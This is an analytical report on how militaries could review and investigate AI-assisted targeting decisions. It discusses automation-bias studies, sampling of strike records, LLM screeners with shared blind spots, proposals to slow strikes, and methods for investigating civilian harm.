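The IDF has documented its rules, but this does not show that analysts followed them. B.'s testimony does not establish how long hundreds of other people spent on their reviews, and the IDF's account contains no figures for review times or rejections. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

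If the officers are right, a lack of staff does not fully explain the short checks. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the targeting centre. Half an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, or about 62 hours per soldier. This is only a rough comparison, because the soldiers had other work and the list kept changing. One officer who defended the practice told Abraham that junior militants did not merit the time, which suggests that the army also chose to keep the checks short.

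### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias could explain quick approvals, but experiments in military settings have had mixed results. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had either 10 or 7 seconds in each of ten rounds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied the adviser, how much testing and training it had supposedly had, and whether the advice was correct.

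Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 percent for those with more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may therefore be the most likely to defer to it. These figures include people who rightly accepted good advice, so they measure reliance on AI and not only automation bias.

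In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Wrong advice led cadets to change their answer in 3.9 percent of all such rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

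The cadets' 3.9 percent is only 20 changed answers. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, so the study cannot show that military training caused the difference. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of software. But about half of the 516 rounds would have had correct advice, and the 229 counted as rejections make up nearly all of those. The count probably includes many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right and there was no reason to change it.

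*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found distrust of software among Israeli personnel deciding on strikes. The three built a replica of a real targeting system. They ran two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when relying on human intelligence officers than on software output, especially if they expected high civilian harm. More detailed information eliminated the gap, and the study found no evidence of automation bias.

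Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. Approving fewer strikes shows caution, but not an ability to identify bad nominations. An experiment can hardly reproduce the pressure B. described, with superiors shouting for more targets. If B.'s account is accurate, Lavender may not be a good example of automation bias, because commanders had told staff to accept its output. Kahn and colleagues likewise attribute over-reliance to the organisation's decision, rather than the individual operator's bias, when people are told under its procedures to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

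There is less evidence on time pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in harder rounds. But difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists and found automation bias in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure appeared to worsen the resulting loss of accuracy, although the pathologists were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment.

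Studies outside the military suggest that automation bias depends partly on who is using the system. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work than when online workers judged subjects in which they had no stake. But expertise may not prevent the bias when a system is nearly always right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This fits B.'s account of officers who checked less once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time.

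### Whether review without AI is better

Defenders of these tools can object that critics compare them with an ideal human review that rarely existed. The mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the disputed records at Baghuz both happened without AI. People also defer to other people. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1 percent) as after advice from an AI (6.5 percent). B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

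Software could improve both the reviewer's judgement and the record of the review. It can log every page a reviewer opens, which paper files cannot do, and it can show the evidence for a nomination beside the score. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations of this kind encouraged participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. The IDF also says that its tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

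The Post's reporting on Israel allows a partial comparison of targeting before and after the move to AI, and it is unfavourable to the software. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. After the move to AI, reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. An internal audit also found that one language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer. But the army changed its staffing, rules and tolerance for civilian deaths over the same years, so the software alone cannot explain the difference.

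A more accurate system can still make more mistakes if it produces far more targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the IDF, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the AI system produced 100 a day. If the analysts were wrong 10 percent of the time, they made five mistakes a year. A system with half that error rate would make five mistakes a day, and reviewers would have far less time to check each target.

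Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of real target reviews with and without AI. A fair test would give reviewers with AI and reviewers without it the same files, some with planted errors, and the same time for each file. It would compare how many errors each group caught and whether an outsider could reconstruct the reasons for their decisions from the records.

### When nobody approved the individual target

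Sometimes a person approves a list rather than each target on it. One of Abraham's sources said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative to a system that tracked when targets entered their homes. B. said of the houses the army bombed that officers "didn't go through them one by one". If these accounts are accurate, an investigator would learn little from timing the final approvals. The more important questions are what score was high enough, why the officer added those 1,200 people, and what anyone had to confirm before a strike.

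With an autonomous weapon, the equivalent decision is whether to activate it, regardless of whether the law treats what follows as one attack or several. The same signs of real review apply, but to the area and mission instead of the target. An investigator can check how long the officer studied the area, whether anyone looked for recent evidence of civilians there, and whether the officer had read how the weapon performed in similar terrain. A command can also test its officers with planted missions, for example by proposing an area that contains a busy market and seeing who refuses to activate the weapon.

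Some autonomous weapons have a supervisor who can stop an attack, known as a "human on the loop". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that this oversight breaks down under realistic conditions, partly because of automation bias and short decision times. An investigator can test this claim for a particular strike by working out whether the supervisor had a real chance to intervene. Suppose one person supervises 12 drones, each of which displays its target eight seconds before firing, and the supervisor needs five seconds to judge a target. If three drones find targets at the same moment, the supervisor has time to judge only one before the eight seconds run out. The supervisor could have prevented the other two strikes only by stopping them without judging the targets, so the investigator should turn to whoever decided that one person could supervise 12 drones.

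## Choosing which decisions to examine when there are thousands

Replaying a nomination and working out what its reviewer did can take a team days, so a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day has to choose which decisions to examine. Suppose that checking one decision record takes two hours, enough to open the sources, compare the times and look for dismissed warnings. Checking all 1,000 records would take 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour working days. A full investigation with interviews and fresh evidence might take 200 hours, so investigating every target would take 200,000 hours, more than 100 people's work for a year. Both durations are assumptions, but even if they were halved, the force would need 125 people to check each day's records and could fully investigate only a small share of its strikes.

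The United States has far fewer people for this work. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. At two hours a file, nine people would need about 360 working days to check the roughly 13,000 American targets in Iran. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team fell to one person, who would need 13 years to check the same targets. The Advocate reports that the command had said it needed at least nine. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the programme.

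A command can choose which files to examine by following reports of harm, searching the records for warning signs, drawing a random sample or having software read everything. These methods find different errors, so a command that relies on only one will miss some.

### Reports of harm

Investigators who follow reports of harm reach the worst cases first, and a few strikes can account for most of the deaths. Three American strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243, according to the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* from Senator Jack Reed's office. If those three had been among 13,000 strikes, a random sample of 299 would have had about a 93 percent chance of missing all of them.

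The method works only if someone reads the reports. In April 2026 the New York Times found that the bombing of Iran had damaged 22 schools and 17 medical facilities, according to Medill. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Cooper in May how many schools US forces had bombed, he replied that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, according to Capitol Releases. That ratio counts investigations, so it doesn't measure how often strikes went wrong.

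Cooper acknowledged that CENTCOM had not looked into the reports, although Pentagon policy required it to, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on them and could link only the Minab school to an American strike. He may be right, since Israel was also bombing Iran. But if five people each worked two ten-hour days, they had about two and a half hours of work for each of the 39 sites. That is enough to compare a location with the strike log, but hardly enough to obtain new imagery or find witnesses.

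Even a command that reads every report will miss strikes in places where nobody survived or nobody could get a message out. It will also miss bad decisions that did no harm. If an officer approves a bomb on the wrong building and the building is empty, nobody complains, but the same carelessness could kill a family the next day. Under the reasonable commander test, that strike deserves a review as much as one that killed people.

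### Automatic flags

A program can search the decision records every night, without relying on outsiders, and flag decisions with old data, low confidence scores, dismissed warnings or very short reviews. This search might have flagged the Minab strike within a day. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described alerts built into the targeting platform that the intelligence was out of date. Officials reportedly ignored them for "expediency".

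But the list might have been very long. CNN's account, carried by KEYT, describes commanders bypassing such warnings about potential targets as they rushed at the start of the war, and the school was only one of those targets. If hundreds of files carried the same alert, reviewers would have needed another criterion to place the school near the top.

Reviewers could choose which strikes to examine by checking for civilian buildings nearby. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The tool always searches the No Strike List, a register of protected sites that can be out of date, and the user picks the radius and any other lists. After each strike, reviewers could repeat the search with a wider radius and newer lists, then examine any strike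 whose record left out a nearby school.

A flag can respond only to data that the program can reach. In 2019, an analyst noted that the Minab site appeared to have become a school, according to press reports cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The analyst entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, so a search of that database could not have found it. Flags also miss errors that combine recent data with a high confidence score. If this morning's image shows trucks outside a food market and the software scores it 0.95 as a supply depot, a flag based on the data's age or the score will not catch the error.

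### What a random sample can show

Random sampling can find errors that no one reported and no flag anticipated. It is also the only one of the four methods that gives an unbiased estimate of how often decisions go wrong. If a share *p* of all decisions contain an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error, the force needs a sample large enough that:

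(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, the force must check 299 files, which takes about 600 hours. If 0.1 percent are wrong, it must check 2,995 files, which takes about 6,000 hours. The size of the campaign hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so checking 299 files gives almost the same assurance for 10,000 strikes as for 100,000.

If reviewers check 300 random files and find no errors, the true error rate could still be close to 1 percent at the same level of confidence. Across the 13,500 US strikes that Foreign Policy In Focus counts in Iran, a 1 percent error rate would mean about 135 mistakes.

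This calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error in the files they check. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in financial documents and tested whether human readers could find them. The readers caught 61 percent of general errors, such as impossible dates, but only 45 percent of those that required financial knowledge and 44 percent of those that required reasoning across the document. Strike files differ from financial documents, but reviewers could easily miss a similar share of errors in a two-hour check. If they catch only half, the required sample doubles to about 600 files, and finding no errors in 300 files is consistent with about 270 mistakes in 13,500 strikes.

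Reviewers will miss some errors however carefully they read the record. For example, a record can be complete and consistent but still repeat a false label from an old database. For part of the sample, the force should therefore gather new evidence, such as later imagery or local records of what a building was used for.

### Sampling the riskier decisions more heavily

In stratified sampling, the force uses flags to divide its strikes into groups by risk, then samples randomly within each group, taking a larger share from the riskier ones. Suppose the flags mark 1,500 of 13,500 strikes as high risk, and 5 percent of those decisions contain an error, compared with 0.5 percent of the rest. All the figures below are assumed or calculated from these assumptions.

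| | High risk | Other strikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,500 | 12,000 | 13,500 |
| Errors | 75 | 60 | 135 |
| Errors expected in a simple random sample of 600 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6 |
| Errors expected in a sample of 400 high-risk and 200 other files | 20 | 1 | 21 |

For the same 1,200 hours of work, the stratified sample finds more than three times as many errors. Its raw error rate is 21 in 600, or 3.5 percent, which would greatly overstate the problem if someone published it as the rate for the campaign. To correct this, analysts weight each group's rate by its share of all strikes:

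(1,500 × 5% + 12,000 × 0.5%) ÷ 13,500 = 1%

The estimate for the whole campaign becomes slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.46 percentage points instead of 0.41, because the force has read fewer ordinary files. Finding 15 more errors to learn from is worth the lost precision. But the force must still read some ordinary files, because almost half of the errors are in that group, and reading those 200 files is its only chance of discovering that the flags are based on the wrong criteria.

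A low average error rate does not show whether a particular strike was sound. A force with a 0.1 percent error rate would still make about 13 mistakes in 13,500 strikes, and a family whose house was bombed needs to know whether that strike was one of them. The Israeli army's reported sample check of Lavender had the same limitation. Mistakes also count equally in an average, although one may destroy an empty shed and another a full classroom. A credible report that a strike caused serious harm should therefore lead to a review of that strike, whatever the sample found.

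### Having software read every record

AI could affordably read all the records. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best model cost about 30 cents a paper. At that price, reading 13,500 files would cost about $4,000, though strike records with video would cost more.

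That model, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the weakest tool caught 30. The tests ran from March to June 2026, so newer models may do better. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. If a screener made 51 comments on each strike file, a day of 1,000 targets would produce about 51,000 comments, and people would need some 850 hours to review them at one minute each.

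A screener that flags whole files would create less work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files contain an error, and the screener flags seven of them along with 5 percent of the sound files. People could check the flagged files, about 57 in total, in 114 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for all 1,000. Only about one flag in eight would be right, so reviewers would have to stay careful through long runs of false alarms. Three errors would remain among the 943 files the screener passed, and only random checks of those files could reveal them.

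The errors that software misses may be the ones that matter most in targeting. Seven of Litvak's planted errors escaped every system, and all seven were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A strike file might similarly lack any recent check on who uses the building. An ordinary program can catch that gap if the form has a field for the check, but missing information is harder to notice when nobody thought to request it.

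#### Shared blind spots

Using a second model to check the first helps less if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, while random choices would be expected to match 33 percent of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

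*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested AI models that judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts against set criteria. On the most confident errors of a fast classifier called Jev, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of those models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the agreement may reflect questionable human labels, but the result suggests that approval by two models is a weak basis for clearing a strike.

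Litvak's results seem more hopeful, because pooling the findings of every system raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. But Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it and did not penalize false alarms, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch needed the second model to be right where the first was wrong. Even in Litvak's test, the systems tended to miss the same errors. If the 11 listed versions had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given one would have been about 1 in 6,500, but they all missed the same seven in 100. A sensible rule for strike records is that a doubt raised by any model justifies a person opening the file, and that no file should be closed just because the models agree.

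AI judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen when a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is marking, and so marks the wrong answer as right.

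A force should therefore avoid screening nominations with a model from the same family as the one that made them. Changing the supplier may not be enough, since models from different companies also share errors. Giving the screener different evidence may help more. A second model that sees only the same satellite image and old label is unlikely to disagree with the first, whereas one that also searches school registers and recent photographs might.

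#### Testing the screener

The force can measure how many errors a screener misses by planting some in copies of old strike records. Using these copies avoids the risk of attacking a false target and keeps the original log intact. Some copies might put a new date on an old observation, while others might omit the note of a phone call that settled a doubt. The force should report the results separately for each type of error, because a screener that catches 95 percent of altered dates but only 10 percent of omissions could still have a good average.

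Someone also has to check the test. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used a language model to plant errors in scientific papers. Researchers examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. Litvak had to discard a first set because the models found the errors too easily. Nobody knows how closely his final set matches the mistakes in real papers, and a military couldn't tell how closely its own set matched real mistakes until it had investigated enough of its strikes. The set would also need records without errors, as in tests of human reviewers.

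The Pentagon has already tried AI for related work. According to The Intercept, the civilian protection centre developed an assistant that cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. The Intercept mentions no figure for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the assistant would be good at selecting decisions to examine.

Using all four methods would still require a substantial staff. On a day with 1,000 targets, a command might check five files because of reported harm, 100 because of flags, 57 selected by the AI screener and 50 chosen at random. If no file were selected twice, checking these 212 files would take 424 hours, or one day's work for 53 people. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme had more than 160 staff at the end of 2024, according to CIVIC research cited by Just Security. They had other duties, but this much checking seems to have been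 feasible before the cuts.

### Slowing strikes when review falls behind

If a force cannot check even a well-chosen share of its decisions, it can hire more reviewers or strike fewer targets. Proposals to slow strikes range from delaying them by a few seconds to halting the use of AI for targeting.

ARI proposes the shortest delay: it wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time brings little benefit after about seven. One of the two studies it cites for this concerned drivers in automated cars, so the range is only a rough guide to weapons. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that cannot wait that long.

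A five-second delay for each of 1,000 targets would total 83 minutes, spread across many teams, so the rule would barely slow a campaign. It would also do little about decision-support systems, since even the brief checks that one Israeli officer described took 20 seconds. Nobody can verify in five seconds how people use a building, and ARI presents the delay as necessary for judgement but not sufficient.

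A cap tied to review capacity could have a larger effect. If reviewers had to check one strike in five, forty reviewers who each checked four files a day could cover 160, so the force could strike up to 800 targets a day. This limit would have cut the number of targets struck on the first day in Iran by about a fifth but left the campaign's average of about 340 a day unchanged. With a single reviewer, the limit would be 20. Commanders who wanted to strike more would have a reason to hire reviewers, but also to rush the checks. Planting errors in the files could show whether the checks had become superficial.

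Reviewers could do much of the checking before a war begins. About 9,000 of the American targets in Iran were not dynamic, and planners had worked on many of them for months or years. Forty people could have checked all 9,000 files, at two hours each, in about 56 working days. The real figure would differ, because planners added some of those targets during the fighting and reviewers would have had to recheck files that changed.

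#### An automatic pause after grave harm

In Foreign Policy In Focus, analyst Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation. Hudson compares this to the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new features once its service has failed more often than an agreed limit. A pause makes most sense when one flaw may affect many targets. If an outdated database led to one mistaken strike, every other target that relies on that database is suspect, and investigating the first strike may take months.

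Suspending Maven in "comparable missions" could stop most of the air campaign because, according to Hudson, it supported almost all of the US strikes in Iran. Suspending only the software might not help, because analysts could keep choosing targets by hand from the same database. It would be more practical to suspend the targets that share the suspected flaw, such as every building that nobody had observed for five years, until someone had rechecked them. Rechecking 1,000 such targets would take 250 people one day.

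The trigger could also discourage commanders from finding harm or acknowledging it promptly, because admitting that they bombed a school could ground their aircraft. CENTCOM had left dozens of reports unexamined even without that incentive. The rule would work better if evidence from outside the command could trigger a pause. An enemy might then invent casualties to stop the bombing, so someone independent would have to check the evidence quickly, perhaps against satellite imagery and the strike log.

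#### Human Rights Watch's moratorium

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet several conditions. Systems must not use unreliable data or data gathered in violation of human rights. People must keep meaningful control, with operations kept to a speed and scale they can mentally handle, and machines must not make life-and-death decisions in practice. All systems must be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The organisation adds that self-imposed time pressure cannot excuse missed precautions, a point that applies mainly to planned targets.

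The moratorium would prevent errors that come from the AI itself, including those nobody yet knows how to detect, but not mistakes like the Belgrade embassy bombing, which happened without AI. The conditions for lifting it also set no numerical threshold. No system is perfectly reliable, so states would need to agree on an acceptable error rate and a way to measure it, or the moratorium could last indefinitely. They could measure the error rate with random samples and planted errors, but deciding what rate is acceptable is a moral and political choice.

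### The military case against delay

Military officers reply that delay also gets people killed. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that every bomb at first needed approval from the four-star general in charge of CENTCOM. He said the restrictive rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people had died as a result. He also recalled planners telling him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

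Nobody can know what killing Mullah Omar that night would have led to. Deptula's examples also concern permission before a strike, and he blamed the delays on policy, including a demand for complete certainty that some strikes would cause no collateral damage. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards delays no strike. His examples are a stronger argument against a cap or a moratorium, which could stop an attack that a careful reviewer would have approved.

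Deptula also argues that tools designed to limit civilian harm in counter-insurgency would be of little use in a war with China, where he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He says many would be military sites far from civilians, such as deeply buried command centres. A defence official told the magazine that Chinese jamming could send some weapons into civilian areas, so speed would raise the risk. No likely staff could check one in five of tens of thousands of daily strikes. A random sample of 299, however, would still take about 600 hours, so scale is a good argument against a proportional cap but not against sampling.

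Self-defence is the clearest case for acting without delay, and both ARI's proposal and existing law allow for it. Yet a force under fire can sometimes wait. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, watched gunmen in an Afghan town attack an American convoy from four directions. The rules allowed him to bomb their positions, but he could see that the fire was not destroying vehicles, and he feared for civilians in nearby buildings. He and his wingman held back, and a gunship with more suitable weapons destroyed the positions 15 minutes later. If vehicles had been exploding, or no gunship had been near, soldiers could have died because he waited.

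A simple comparison helps separate targets that can wait from those that cannot. A further check before a strike prevents more harm than it causes when:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *q* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the nomination is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *H* is the harm of a mistaken strike, *q* is the chance of losing the target during the check, and *L* is the harm of losing it. Suppose an old building file has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a check would catch half of such errors, and the chance of losing the target is 0.1 percent. The check is worthwhile unless losing the target would be more than 25 times as harmful as a mistaken strike. For a mobile launcher with a 1 percent chance of error and a 50 percent chance of escaping, a check that also catches half of errors is worthwhile only if a mistaken strike would be more than 100 times as harmful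 as losing the launcher.

These numbers are invented, and militaries have published little of the data needed to replace them, such as how many targets escaped during checks or how many mistaken nominations the checks stopped. The law also requires feasible precautions whatever the result of the calculation. Some fixed targets are urgent too. An air-defence radar may endanger every aircraft sent over it, and waiting until the second day to strike it could lose the advantage of surprise. The argument for striking quickly is much weaker for a building with no known role in the first hours of the fighting.

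Any rule that slows strikes will need an exemption for self-defence, and commanders will have a reason to stretch it. The dispute over Baghuz shows how hard it can be to check a self-defence claim later. A force could let these strikes go ahead at once and discourage misuse by reviewing a larger share of them afterwards than of other strikes.

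## Running the investigation of a single strike

After a strike, the force that made it secures the evidence, intelligence analysts assess the damage, and a specialist team looks for civilian harm. An appointed officer or criminal investigator then finds out who did what. AI gives each of them more evidence to collect and new ways to repeat the original mistake.

### Preserving the records

The commander responsible for the strike, or the command's lawyer, should order everyone who holds evidence, ideally within hours, to keep it. The order has to cover the decision record, drone video, radio recordings and chat messages, because many systems overwrite old files automatically. If software proposed the target, the order should also cover the exact model version, its settings and the databases it used. The force can store a copy of that version that nobody can alter and keep using the live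 system. A contractor that hosts the software needs the same order.

Congress required an independent review of how the Pentagon handles civilian casualties, and the Pentagon asked RAND, a US research institute, to do it. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) found that many records were incomplete even without AI. During the campaign against Islamic State, staff typed some strike logs by hand. The military replaced the program that stored strike video, and one official had to fly to another country to fetch a hard copy of the old database. Video of strikes made in self-defence was often the hardest to find.

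Physical evidence can disappear too. After the Baghuz strike, coalition forces bulldozed the blast site, as Ramming Chappell (2024) recounts.

### Battle damage assessment

US doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three phases. In the first, analysts check whether the weapon hit its aim point and how much physical damage it did, often using a single source such as the aircraft's video. In the second, they combine more sources to judge functional damage, meaning whether the target can still operate. In the third, they estimate the effect on the wider system the target belonged to, such as an air-defence network.

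A mistaken strike can pass all three phases. In the invented warehouse case, the first phase would show that the bomb hit its aim point and the roof collapsed. The second would show that no trucks were using the loading dock, so analysts would conclude that the "military store" was out of action. In the third, they might notice that military supplies in the area were moving as before. That could be the first sign that the warehouse never held any, but analysts could also conclude that the enemy had other stores.

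Since 2019, US commanders have also had to order a collateral damage assessment, which covers damage outside the target's boundary. The four workers died inside the boundary, so this assessment could miss them too.

Software can compare images from before and after a strike and mark damaged buildings within minutes. This speeds up the first phase, but if the software takes the target's description from a database that wrongly listed the building as a military store, it will report that a military store was destroyed. Someone who did not help nominate the target should therefore check what the building was, as well as whether the bomb destroyed it.

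### Assessing civilian harm

The US military created small teams, now called civilian harm assessment cells, to find out whether a strike hurt civilians. A case starts with a report from military personnel or from outsiders such as relatives, journalists and aid groups. The cell checks whether US forces carried out a strike at the reported place and time. If they did, it gathers video, logs and other evidence and decides whether the report is "credible", which officially means that the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. A commander can then order a fuller investigation.

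Aerial video is weak evidence that nobody died. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of 21 cases in Afghanistan in 2010 in which ground investigators found civilian casualties. Aerial video assessments had missed the casualties in 19 of those cases. Aerial cameras cannot show who is under a collapsed roof, so the military tends to detect small incidents in the open and miss larger ones inside buildings. During the campaign against Islamic State, military sources helped identify 168 of 191 confirmed incidents, but outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017.

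Even so, assessors often treated video that showed no casualties as a reason to reject a report. A simple calculation shows why that is usually wrong. Suppose a neighbour's account makes it 70 percent likely that a strike on a house killed civilians, and that video misses such deaths nine times in ten. If the video shows nothing, the probability becomes:

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) ≈ 0.68

The probability has hardly changed, and the report still meets the "more likely than not" standard. But McNerney and colleagues found that assessors of strikes on buildings often wanted positive proof from military sources. Assessors rejected reports of deaths at a school near Raqqa, Syria, in March 2017, then reversed the decision after Human Rights Watch interviewed local people.

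Assessors also have to decide who was a civilian. Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* relays a New York Times account in which unnamed officials said the Pentagon's assessment had counted every adult man at the site as a fighter, armed or not. Targeting software creates a similar risk, because if the cell relies on the software's classification of a dead man as a militant, it assumes the disputed judgement it should be checking.

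AI could help by translating local reports and matching them with strike logs. But a misspelt village name could lead it to reject a true report, so people should check a sample of the reports it can't match. Better records would probably save more time than AI would. After one series of coalition and Iraqi strikes, a team of ten had to piece together three days of events from several incompatible systems to learn whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building.

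### A safety inquiry or a disciplinary one

The next step is to decide what kind of inquiry to open. In an administrative investigation, a commander appoints an officer to establish the facts and recommend changes or discipline. States have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes, and trained criminal investigators should take over when the evidence suggests one. Neither kind of inquiry encourages witnesses to admit mistakes, because an admission could end their careers.

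A third kind of investigation is the safety investigation, which the US Air Force can hold after a serious aircraft accident. Investigators may promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use the protected statements to punish them. A separate accident board gathers evidence for legal proceedings and the public. Both boards can use factual evidence such as flight data, but the safety board does not share the protected statements with the accident board.

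The arrangement would suit AI-assisted strikes, where the cause of harm may be a habit shared by a whole team. The reviewer who dismissed the warning about old data in the warehouse case might say nothing when facing punishment, but with protection might explain that the warning appeared on most files and that a supervisor had told everyone to ignore it. That answer would help the force protect people near hundreds of other targets. Just Security argues that harm involving AI may come more often from collective failures, such as poor training or testing, than from one person's misconduct.

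There is evidence that fear of punishment hinders investigations. Military personnel told McNerney and colleagues that they were apprehensive about investigations, and several reports whose stated purpose was learning had recommended discipline. The review proposed a standard system for reporting civilian harm, separate from these investigations.

The main objection is that a safety inquiry could protect people who broke the law. Confidentiality should therefore cover a witness's statement but not the act it describes, so that prosecutors could still use logs, video and other witnesses. If there are signs of a deliberate attack on civilians or a falsified record, criminal investigators should investigate before the safety inquiry does. US military law requires investigators to warn suspects of their right to silence, and answers given without that warning may be unusable in court.

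A sensible default is to open a safety inquiry into every strike that reviewers select, and to run a disciplinary or criminal inquiry alongside it when there is specific evidence against someone. Whoever leads either inquiry should come from outside the chain of command that approved the strike. Both inquiries would need a software specialist who does not work for the company that built the system.

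### Interviews, site visits and outside evidence

Investigators should separately interview each person who approved the strike, and ask what they remember before showing them the logs. Witnesses who see the logs first may adopt that version of events. The logs can then reveal where a witness's memory differs from the record, as the tapes from the Vincennes did. For AI-assisted strikes, investigators also need to ask what the approver thought the score meant, what would have led them to reject the strike and how much pressure there was to approve it. They should also interview whoever set the score threshold and whoever decided to install the latest update.

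Civilian witnesses know things that no military system recorded, such as who used a building and when, but US investigators have seldom asked them. *In Search of Answers*, a 2020 study by CIVIC and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, analysed 228 US investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators visited the site in 16 percent of cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent, according to the research team's summary in Just Security, *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*.

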